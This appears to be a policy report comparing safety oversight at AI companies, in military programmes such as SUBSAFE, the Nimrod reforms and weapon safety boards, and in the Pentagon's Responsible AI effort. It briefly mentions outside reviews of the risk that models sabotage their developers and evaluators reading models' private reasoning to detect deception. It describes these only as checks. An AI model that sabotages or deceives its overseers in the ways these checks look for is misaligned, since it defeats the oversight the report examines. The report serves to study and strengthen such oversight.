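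Auditing only how a company makes decisions would be a mistake, though it might be tempting because these audits are the cheapest. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with the credit-reporting company Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, so an auditor who read only its documents could have given it a good report, even though it had left a known software weakness unrepaired.

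They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly from the company's answers to detailed questions. This protects secrets, but the reviewers have to trust that the answers are complete. Companies can also change the arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

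Yearly audits are normal in other industries but may be too slow for AI models. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of 110 days between major model releases. A company working at that pace would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits as a minimum, with rapid reviews when something unexpected happens. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so it could finish before the next release.

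Without access to interviews and incident records, auditors can confirm that a rule exists but not that people follow it. Companies can also grant partial access. For example, OpenAI has let Apollo Research read its models' private reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate, which let the evaluators look for deception while making it harder to copy large amounts of data.

### What have AI companies promised?

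In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies for SaferAI, which rates how such companies manage risk. They scored each policy from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the scores.

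The median score for governance was 20%. A company with the best existing policy on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying others.

| What the policy should provide for | Highest scores | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25% | 9 |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | At least 4 |
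| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | 9 |
| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | 11 |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | 8 |

These scores depend on judgement, so small differences between them mean little. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write the policy that got the top score for external audit. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason to trust that score somewhat less.

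The scores also measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Meta and Amazon scored 0% for internal audit, although Schuett notes that the big technology companies all seem to have internal auditors. Their AI safety policies probably give those auditors no role. A high score can be equally misleading. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so the reviewers could have approved a dangerous decision that followed them.

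Published promises now have some legal force in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. This makes the promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have the strongest formal power. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee has four members, including its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and can halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter described this power more mildly, as the ability to request delays until the company meets certain conditions. According to the OpenAI policy quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the board may reverse a decision by the company's leaders.

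Anthropic divided its oversight differently. The details in the table come from its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, so some of these powers may have changed.

| Body | Position | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board members, without Altman | Can demand information, review decisions and halt releases | Nobody outside knows whether it has ever halted one |
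| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | An executive | Approves training and release decisions with the chief executive, and receives anonymous reports from staff | May have to judge decisions that the officer helped to make |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the board | Sees safety reports before a release, and can elect and remove some directors | Consulted about safety policy, with no veto mentioned |

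Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was closest to the daily work and could probably act fastest. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. If the officer did both, the post was integrated rather than separate, whatever its title. The Trust is much more independent, but replacing directors is a slow way to respond to a model due for release in a week. That power is better suited to dealing with a board that repeatedly ignores danger.

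OpenAI's committee has a different problem, which is getting reliable information. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, which sits below the committee, reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can decide without the group. OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit, meaning its policy gave the committee no internal auditors of its own to check what those leaders reported. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

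Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. This makes it hard to tell whether the committee rarely needs to use its power or is unwilling to. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delayed each year without revealing anything about the models.

### Which outside checks have started?

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level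 access.

| Check | Does it bind companies? | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | METR has started |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Agreements signed for a first phase |
| White House accord | No | Signed in September |
| EU code of practice | Signing is optional, but the law behind it is binding | In force since August 2025 |
| Illinois's audit duty | Yes | Not started, due in 2028 |

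Voluntary checks are moving fastest, but the companies being checked set most of the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, weeks after promising them editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before choose what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

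To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators may need details that the company wants to keep secret. The September promises still improved on earlier policies, because none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Money creates another conflict. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it may still not want to upset a business partner. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators that would use their own money. This funding would make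 the evaluators more independent, though perhaps less able to afford enough staff.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. This seems right, because the companies have promised evaluators access and a large say over their own reports, but apparently no authority to stop work. An evaluator who finds a serious danger can tell the company and perhaps the public, but must rely on others to act.

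The White House accord itself puts little pressure on companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A weak common standard can therefore give a company an excuse to do less than it had promised.

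According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of the most serious risks works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the assessment, so they could set up a strong internal audit function or just rename a small existing team.

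### Would a mixed arrangement answer both cases?

Safety engineers could work in the development team but report to a head of safety outside the project. Working in the team would let them influence designs early and understand the tests. The head of safety could set their pay, protect their time and compare their reports with those from other teams. Someone with no responsibility for the schedule could decide on exceptions to safety rules, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's independent technical authority to do. Hinze's study of construction projects gives weak support for having safety staff report to someone outside the project.

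Some of the conflict would remain, because an engineer who spends two years with a team will tend to adopt its hopes for the product, even if someone outside the team sets her pay. Moving her sooner would keep her more detached but waste some of what she had learned. The separate staff would still depend on the team for information unless they could see the original test results and logs. That access is probably more useful than another committee, since every later check relies on it.

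A small developer could not afford all of these people. It could start by changing who sets its safety engineers' pay, which requires no new staff, and could hire an outside firm for occasional audits. It should also decide in advance what happens when a safety engineer and a research lead disagree. Stopping work until a named person outside the project decides gives both of them a reason to settle the matter quickly, whereas if work continues, the research lead can win by waiting until the launch.

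## What can be learned from safety staff in the armed forces?

The armed forces have long employed safety staff in roles that AI companies are still working out, such as safety officers in flying units and members of weapons review boards. The strongest example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Before a submarine goes to sea, three separate offices must agree that signed records prove its hull and emergency systems are sound. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified this way, though other improvements probably contributed.

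Ordinary safety officers are harder to assess. US National Guard helicopter units have them but often give them little time for safety work, and nobody seems to have measured whether full-time officers would prevent accidents there.

### Safety officers with a second job

The National Guard is a largely part-time US reserve force whose army and air branches both fly helicopters. For GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023), auditors analysed ten years of accident records, reviewed safety rules and interviewed people at five units.

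The Guard reported 298 helicopter accidents outside combat in fiscal years 2012 to 2021, in which 28 Guard members died. About 45 of the accidents were serious, meaning they killed or permanently disabled someone, led to extensive hospital treatment, destroyed a helicopter or caused at least $500,000 of damage.

Safety officers at the units told the auditors that they could do more if safety were their main duty. One said, "They will not let you just be the safety guy." Most of the officers also served as pilots and spent almost all their weekday duty time flying. They could do some safety work on the weekends when part-time members train, but had little time to analyse hazards, ask crews about particular aircraft or check the quality of accident reports.

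One of the two Air Guard wings had a full-time chief of safety and the other a part-time one, and neither had the two flight safety officers its staffing plan called for. Each wing's commander decided whether to fill those posts and had reasons not to. Filling them could mean taking a pilot out of a flying squadron, which would visibly reduce flying capacity, and nobody had measured the safety benefit.

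GAO did not test whether full-time safety officers reduce accidents, and the Guard had not analysed the question either. The auditors also chose units that had had serious accidents, so their interviews cannot show whether safety officers in other units were less busy.

Accident rates also provide little evidence about the effect of safety staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Army Guard had lower helicopter accident rates than the active-duty Army, though active units may fly harder missions. The Army Guard had about 2 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours and the Air Guard about 14, even though the Air Guard followed up accidents more thoroughly. But the Air Guard's figure is based on only five accidents, and its crews fly combat search and rescue.

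It is also hard to tell from accident records whether an overworked safety officer contributed to an accident. The auditors studied investigators' accounts of 26 serious Army Guard accidents, which listed 71 contributing causes. Investigators attributed 59 of these causes at least partly to "individual failure", which the Army defines as a soldier knowing the standard and choosing not to follow it. Perrow complained of this pattern, in which inquiries stop at the operator. If a safety officer had no time to notice that crews were ignoring a rule, the investigator might still have recorded only the crew's choice.

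### Did the Guard act on what it learned?

The Army could not say whether the Guard had carried out the recommendations from its own accident investigations. Eight accidents in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 had led to 22 recommendations for the Army as a whole. The responsible offices agreed with 16 and rejected six, but nobody tracked what happened to the 16. States used different systems for recommendations to their own units, although the Army had a database that could have held them all.

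The Air Force could account for all 79 recommendations from serious Air Guard accidents over ten years. By July 2022, units or other offices had acted on 54. The Air Force had closed 13 without action and accepted the risk, nine were still open, and three were duplicates. If closing a recommendation without action turns out to be a mistake, a later investigator can find out who accepted the risk.

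GAO made eight recommendations, five to the Army and three to the Air Force. The table gives their status in November 2026, according to GAO's tracking.

| What GAO asked for | Army | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Track accident recommendations until someone carries them out | Implemented, through a new reporting system | Not asked |
| Keep the worksheets that crews use to rate a flight's risk up to date | Implemented, with a review every year and within 90 days of a change of command | Implemented, with a yearly review |
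| Evaluate crews in flight regularly | Implemented, with more than twice as many evaluations a year in 2025 as in 2023 | Not asked |
| Assess whether safety staff have enough time and resources | Open, with a study due by the end of September 2028 | Implemented, after a review found all three helicopter units had funding for full-time safety staff |
| Write a strategy for fixing gaps in pilot training | Implemented | Implemented |

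The only open recommendation concerns the Army's safety staff, and the study GAO requested will arrive more than five years after the request. The Defense Department agreed with the recommendation but said that the Army Guard had very few full-time posts to give. The Air Force acted quickly, but funding a full-time post does not ensure that the person in it has time for safety work.

"Implemented" also means only that GAO accepted what the service had done, not that accidents fell. At 4.5 serious accidents a year, detecting a moderate fall would take decades. The Army's study could provide an earlier answer by comparing units that have full-time officers with units that have part-time ones on how many hazards they find and how quickly they fix them.

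### How SUBSAFE began

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation of the sinking after the Columbia accident (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

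The Navy had a warning about Thresher's pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If those joints were typical, more than 400 of the 3,000 were substandard. A cautious estimate that allows for sampling error is about 250. A safety office with the authority to stop work would have had strong grounds to keep the submarine in the yard.

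The exact cause is still disputed. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some acoustic experts doubt that flooding came first, because a leak at that depth should have been loud enough to show up on recordings. The Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE within two months, without waiting to settle the question.

### How SUBSAFE works

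SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine stays watertight and whether it can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope lets engineers use a set of drawings to mark every relevant structure, pipe and valve, and apply the strictest rules to those parts. A submarine can therefore meet every SUBSAFE requirement and still have a fire or a collision.

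The programme accepts only documentary proof, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. It includes weld records, test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without this evidence, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record the work and show that they restored the system properly.

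The Boeing aircraft with the missing door plug bolts left the factory with no record that they had been removed. Under SUBSAFE, a gap like that in the records is itself a reason to hold a submarine back. This produces a lot of paperwork, but each form concerns a particular weld or valve that an auditor can inspect.

Three offices share control of submarine safety. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and making sure the submarine meets the requirements. A separate technical authority sets those requirements and decides on any exceptions. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official while the other two attend. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must also consider dissenting opinions.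 After the trials, there is a second review before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

This is close to what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA. Sullivan said the Navy treated exceptions as unusual, whereas the shuttle flew with thousands of them. NASA had been studying the Navy's approach since August 2002, and the two organisations finished an interim report about six weeks before Columbia broke up.

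Auditors examine each submarine when it is new and after major maintenance. They also visit the organisations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. The Navy tries to keep staff from treating this work as routine. In annual training, they listen to two minutes of audio of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

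Even so, the programme got worse in the 1980s. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 and made the safety and quality assurance office an independent organisation the next year. The office's audits found discrepancies, and a group of senior engineers then found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had not lost a submarine since 1968, so the decline did not show in its loss record, but auditors found it by examining the work itself.

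### Did SUBSAFE make submarines safer?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, an average of one every three years. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the death toll at 454. Since 1963, the Navy has lost only one submarine, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified.

This change is impressive, but SUBSAFE is not responsible for all of it. Cox's history describes nine commissioned submarines that sank by accident between 1915 and December 1941. Four collided with other vessels and one ran aground, and stronger pipes and valves would not have prevented those accidents. The other four sank because of leaks or during a deep test dive, which is the kind of accident SUBSAFE aims to prevent.

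| Period | Commissioned submarines sunk by accident | Sunk by a leak or during a deep dive |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to December 1941 | 9 | 4 |
| 1946 to 1963 | 3 | 1 (Thresher) |
| After 1963 | 1 (Scorpion) | Unknown |

The table leaves out the Second World War, when accidents are often hard to separate from combat losses. After the war, the Navy was losing a submarine about every six years, so the rate had fallen well before SUBSAFE began.

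Other changes probably helped too. Nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones, which removed some old dangers and added new ones, and navigation improved. After Thresher, the Navy reviewed how it trained crews and operated submarines, and better training could have saved some boats regardless of the condition of their pipes.

Chance is a less likely explanation, but not impossible. The Navy lost one submarine to flooding in the 18 years from 1946 to 1963. At that rate, it would on average have lost about three more in the 55 years to 2018, and the probability of losing none would have been about 5%. But that rate is based on a single accident. If the true rate was one loss every 50 years, the probability would have been about 33%.

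The Navy's claim that it has never lost a certified submarine also depends on excluding Scorpion. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Yet NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, says that Scorpion sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, certification might have helped. A count of sunken submarines leaves out near-disasters. In 1969, USS Chopper plunged far below its test depth after an electrical failure. It returned to port, but the dive had strained the hull so badly that the Navy retired it within days.

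SUBSAFE probably prevented some losses, because it deals directly with known defects such as bad joints and blocked air pipes. It is easier to apply to submarines than it would be to many other systems, because the Navy has a small number of them, uses each for decades and can keep one in port while staff settle a disagreement about a weld.

### The Nimrod crash and named duty holders

Britain reformed its military air safety after a document gave false reassurance about an aircraft that later crashed. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Engineers had added the pipework and the refuelling equipment in stages over many years, and the combination created a hazard that nobody had dealt with.

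Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence worked with the manufacturer, BAE Systems, on a safety case for the Nimrod. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard. Instead, the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had shifted the ministry's attention from airworthiness to saving money.

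Haddon-Cave found that responsibility for airworthiness had become spread so widely that it was hard to tell who held it. One of the ministry's two main changes in response was to set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the organisations that fly and maintain them. It later became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers dangers on land and at sea.

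The ministry also gave named officers, called duty holders, personal responsibility for risks to life. Duty holders sit at three levels, typically the commander of an air station, a more senior operational commander and the head of the service. Each duty holder must make sure the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A station commander who can't do this with the available people and money must stop the activity or refer the risk to the next level.

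A duty holder is a line manager, not a safety specialist. This is a good answer to the worry that managers will leave safety to the safety office, because the commander who wants the aircraft to fly is also personally answerable for the risk. The commander still needs independent advice, since someone responsible for both flying and safety may not want to hear that a risk is intolerable. If the head of the service refuses extra money for repairs, having a named duty holder makes the refusal easier to trace, but the aircraft still needs repair.

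It is hard to tell how many accidents the reforms have prevented. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in March 2010, just before the new authority started work, so there were no later flights by which to judge the reforms. Fatal military crashes are also rare enough in Britain that a few good or bad years would prove little.

### How a weapon passes a safety review

The US military decides who may accept a risk partly by the size of the risk, using a method from MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's standard for system safety. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), calls for engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from those that remain.

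Suppose a new launcher could fire a missile while sailors are loading it. A safety engineer records the hazard and rates the severity and likelihood of the harm. The best remedy is to change the design so that the launcher has no power during loading. If that is impossible, engineers can add a device that blocks the firing signal. A warning light is a weaker remedy, and telling sailors to be careful is among the weakest. The engineer uses tests or analysis to check that the remedy works, then rates the remaining risk.

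Someone must accept that remaining risk before people are exposed to it. 2012 conference slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, list who may accept it. The table uses this list to show who may accept the risk from a hazard that could kill someone.

| Probability | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The service's senior acquisition executive |
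| Remote | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Improbable, generally less than one in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

Representatives of the future users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Some titles have since changed. For example, the Air Force changed the title "program executive officer" to "portfolio acquisition executive" in July 2026, according to AFACPO.

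This method prevents a junior manager from quietly accepting a large risk, but it gives that manager a reason to rate risks low. The programme manager must take the launcher hazard to a superior and persuade the users if it is rated "remote", but can accept it alone if it is rated "improbable".

Tests can rarely show which rating is right. To show with 95% confidence that the launcher fires by mistake in fewer than one loading in a million, testers would need about three million loadings without an accidental firing (0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). According to the same set of slides, engineers should rely on verbal descriptions of probability where there are no failure rates. The rating may then depend mostly on judgement, so people outside the programme need to check it.

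In the US Navy, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board reviews the safety of weapon programmes. It was set up after a 1967 fire on the carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 people. The Navy's ordnance safety organisation chairs the board, so the programme manager does not control the review. The programme team gives the board its hazard analyses, test results and list of remaining risks. A panel of software specialists examines the code that could contribute to an accident and reports to the board. The board can then support the next stage, such as a live firing, or ask for more work first.

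The Army and the Air Force also have review boards. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes a joint working group in which the services' weapon safety specialists discuss common problems, and a separate group of software safety authorities.

How closely the software panel examines a program depends on how much control the program has, so one that can fire a weapon without a person stepping in gets much closer scrutiny than one that only displays information. For the most dangerous functions, engineers must analyse the requirements, design and code, and then run thorough safety tests.

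### Where learned behaviour strains the process

This kind of analysis is much harder for a machine-learning model. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that allows the launcher to fire and check the conditions on it. A model trained to recognise enemy drones stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to the rule "do not fire at friendly aircraft". The requirements are also harder to write, because nobody can list every way a friendly aircraft might look in rain, at dusk or through a damaged camera.

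Testing can make up for only part of this. If each simulated encounter takes ten seconds, three million would take about 347 days on one simulator, or three and a half days on 100. That is feasible, but it only shows how the model performs in the simulator, and an enemy will try to create situations that the designers did not simulate. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had a similar cause, since crews met far more friendly aircraft than the automatic mode was suited to.

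Retraining a model also makes much of the old evidence about it doubtful. When a shipyard replaces a valve, SUBSAFE staff know which part changed and what to test, but retraining a model to recognise one new drone may change its response to other aircraft too. A board that took months to approve the first version may then have to review another soon afterwards.

One way round this is to review a small, conventional part of the system more strictly than the learned part. Engineers could surround the model with ordinary software that blocks firing outside a set area, at any aircraft sending a friendly signal, or more than twice without a person's approval. The board could then examine those limits line by line. This is similar to SUBSAFE's narrow scope. It would not help if the model picked the wrong target inside the permitted area, so the board would still have to judge how much harm the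 limits left possible. (Autonomous weapons also need a separate review by senior officials.)

DeLuca (2024) reported at a defence industry event that a technical group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. A new edition of the standard was possible, but only if a working group recommended it and the department approved.

The Navy has tightened its rules without waiting for an accident. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, when the Navy introduced limited electronic steering controls on Seawolf-class submarines, engineers noticed that the risks resembled those of similar controls in aircraft and set up a safety programme. Military users of machine learning have much less experience to draw on than those engineers, who could copy from decades of work in aviation.

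### Why the military runs two inquiries

After a serious accident, the US military normally keeps its safety inquiry separate from any legal one. The safety inquiry is meant to find the cause quickly, so that other units can avoid the same accident. The legal inquiry gathers evidence the military can use to discipline people, handle compensation claims and explain the accident to the public.

Military safety investigators can promise certain witnesses confidentiality, and the military does not use their statements to punish them. This gives those witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. Suppose a mechanic skipped a check because her supervisor wanted the helicopter back by noon. If she could lose her job for admitting this, she would have good reason to say she did the check. Investigators might then blame the part and have it replaced across the fleet, while other mechanics went on skipping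 the check.

This does not give the mechanic immunity. Legal investigators can examine the same wreckage, recordings and maintenance logs, and can interview her themselves, but they cannot see what she told the safety board in confidence or the board's private deliberations. NASA's reporting system for pilots works similarly, but a separate agency receives the reports, whereas a military safety board belongs to the service that had the accident.

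American courts have protected this arrangement. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), a pilot injured while ejecting had sued companies responsible for his escape equipment, and the companies wanted the confidential statements from the Air Force's safety investigation. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that freedom of information law did not require the Air Force to release them.

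Confidentiality has drawbacks. Bereaved families may never see the most candid account of what happened, and outsiders can't easily check whether a safety board was lenient with its own commanders. Running two inquiries also takes more people and may produce different explanations. Haddon-Cave instead publicly criticised named individuals at the ministry and its contractors. That is fairer to the families and may deter carelessness, but people who expect to be named have more reason to call a lawyer before talking to an investigator.

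The separation also achieves little if the service loses what witnesses tell it. GAO asked for the investigation narratives from 40 serious Army Guard helicopter accidents, but the Army could not supply 14 because their database entries were blank.

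## Who oversees AI safety in defence and government now?

No single office in the US Defense Department decides whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The office that leads on Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy, writes guidance for the armed services to apply. In February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten posts. Weapons face stronger checks, including a review of some autonomous weapons by senior officials. However, the office that oversees realistic weapons testing lost about half its staff in 2025.

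Britain's defence ministry and US civilian agencies rely more on a named senior official in each organisation. This makes it clearer who is answerable, but the US officials are also expected to promote AI. There is little public evidence of how often officials in either country have stopped a project.

### Three people in ten posts

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and added six broad aims, or tenets, in 2021. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides policy, guidance and training, while the department's components, such as the Army and the defence agencies, have to find their own staff and apply the guidance to their own systems.

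The CDAO's Responsible AI Division supports the components. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for this work, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO study. Military Times reports that three were filled in February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

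The department had therefore finished 35 efforts, or about 55%, in roughly four years. That may overstate its progress, because some efforts were harder than others. One of the first that components completed was naming a Responsible AI lead, which is presumably much easier than working out how to test or monitor a system.

The division also organises the Responsible AI Working Council, where components share methods and work on common problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a contribution to government-wide risk management. Both tasks could improve safety, so the gap seems to reflect a shortage of people more than a lack of interest.

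Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. Joint Staff officials, for example, struggled to coordinate work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had trouble getting information on other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that components interpreted the guidance differently, which the council might have resolved.

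The council still has no charter stating what its members must do or how often they must meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again and recommended that the CDAO write a charter. A charter would make a missed meeting more noticeable, but somebody would still have to organise the meetings, so GAO's other recommendation, to deal with the division's staffing needs, is probably more important.

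The department agreed to both recommendations by email. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reported that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, which was only eight days after GAO published them.

GAO had earlier asked the department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 said it would assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on this recommendation and another earlier one, to define who is responsible for collaboration on AI.

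### What ten AI projects reported

Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The table combines results reported by KJZZ, Military Times and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
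| Oversight activities, set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Project requirements | 4 said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Sharing tools and good practice | 6 said it would help them apply the tenets |

The first row offers limited reassurance, because a body can be described in guidance without meeting. The answers on risk are as hard to interpret as near-miss reports, because the six teams that identified risks may have looked harder than the others.

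Three components were uncertain about monitoring, which is more worrying. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have decided yet. But monitoring is easier to build in early than to add to a finished system.

GAO cautions that the survey cannot show how common these problems are across the department. It covered ten of the 378 projects that components had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true total was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The respondents were also describing their own projects, mostly at a time when the council was not meeting.

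The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous projects are likely to be. The Air Force said that suppliers kept the data, algorithms or characteristics of their models secret. More staff could help the Marine Corps, but the Air Force needs contracts that give it access to this information.

Good contract terms may not spread easily from one office to another. In a separate study of AI purchases, GAO found that the department was one of four agencies whose policies did not require staff to collect lessons learned, for example on data rights and testing requirements. Under such policies, an Air Force buyer who persuaded a supplier to disclose its test data would not have to tell anyone how they did it.

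### The case for moving faster

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that whoever learns fastest will win. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that troops using a months-old one are at a disadvantage. He concluded that small teams should give operators tools, get feedback within days and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt, and that failures along the way would speed up learning.

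Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

His argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If an AI assistant writes a poor summary of a maintenance manual, a mechanic can report it and a developer can fix it the next day. Waiting six months for approval would do more harm than the error, and might leave the mechanic with a worse model.

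The same strategy covers AI agents for tasks up to and including "kill chain execution", which means finding and attacking targets. A mistake in that task can kill someone before any feedback arrives. The unclassified strategy requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but no comparable measure of errors or accidents. The 30-day target also leaves little time for outside checks, since even the rapid internal audits that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks.

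The strategy also changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI". Hegseth directed that models be free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". This removes one outside check, because a supplier can no longer forbid a lawful use it considers too dangerous.

According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Hegseth insisted that the department be free to use the models in any way it considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department can reasonably argue that an elected government should decide how its forces fight. But its own reviews then matter more, because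 a lawful use can still be unsafe.

### Does Responsible AI slow things down?

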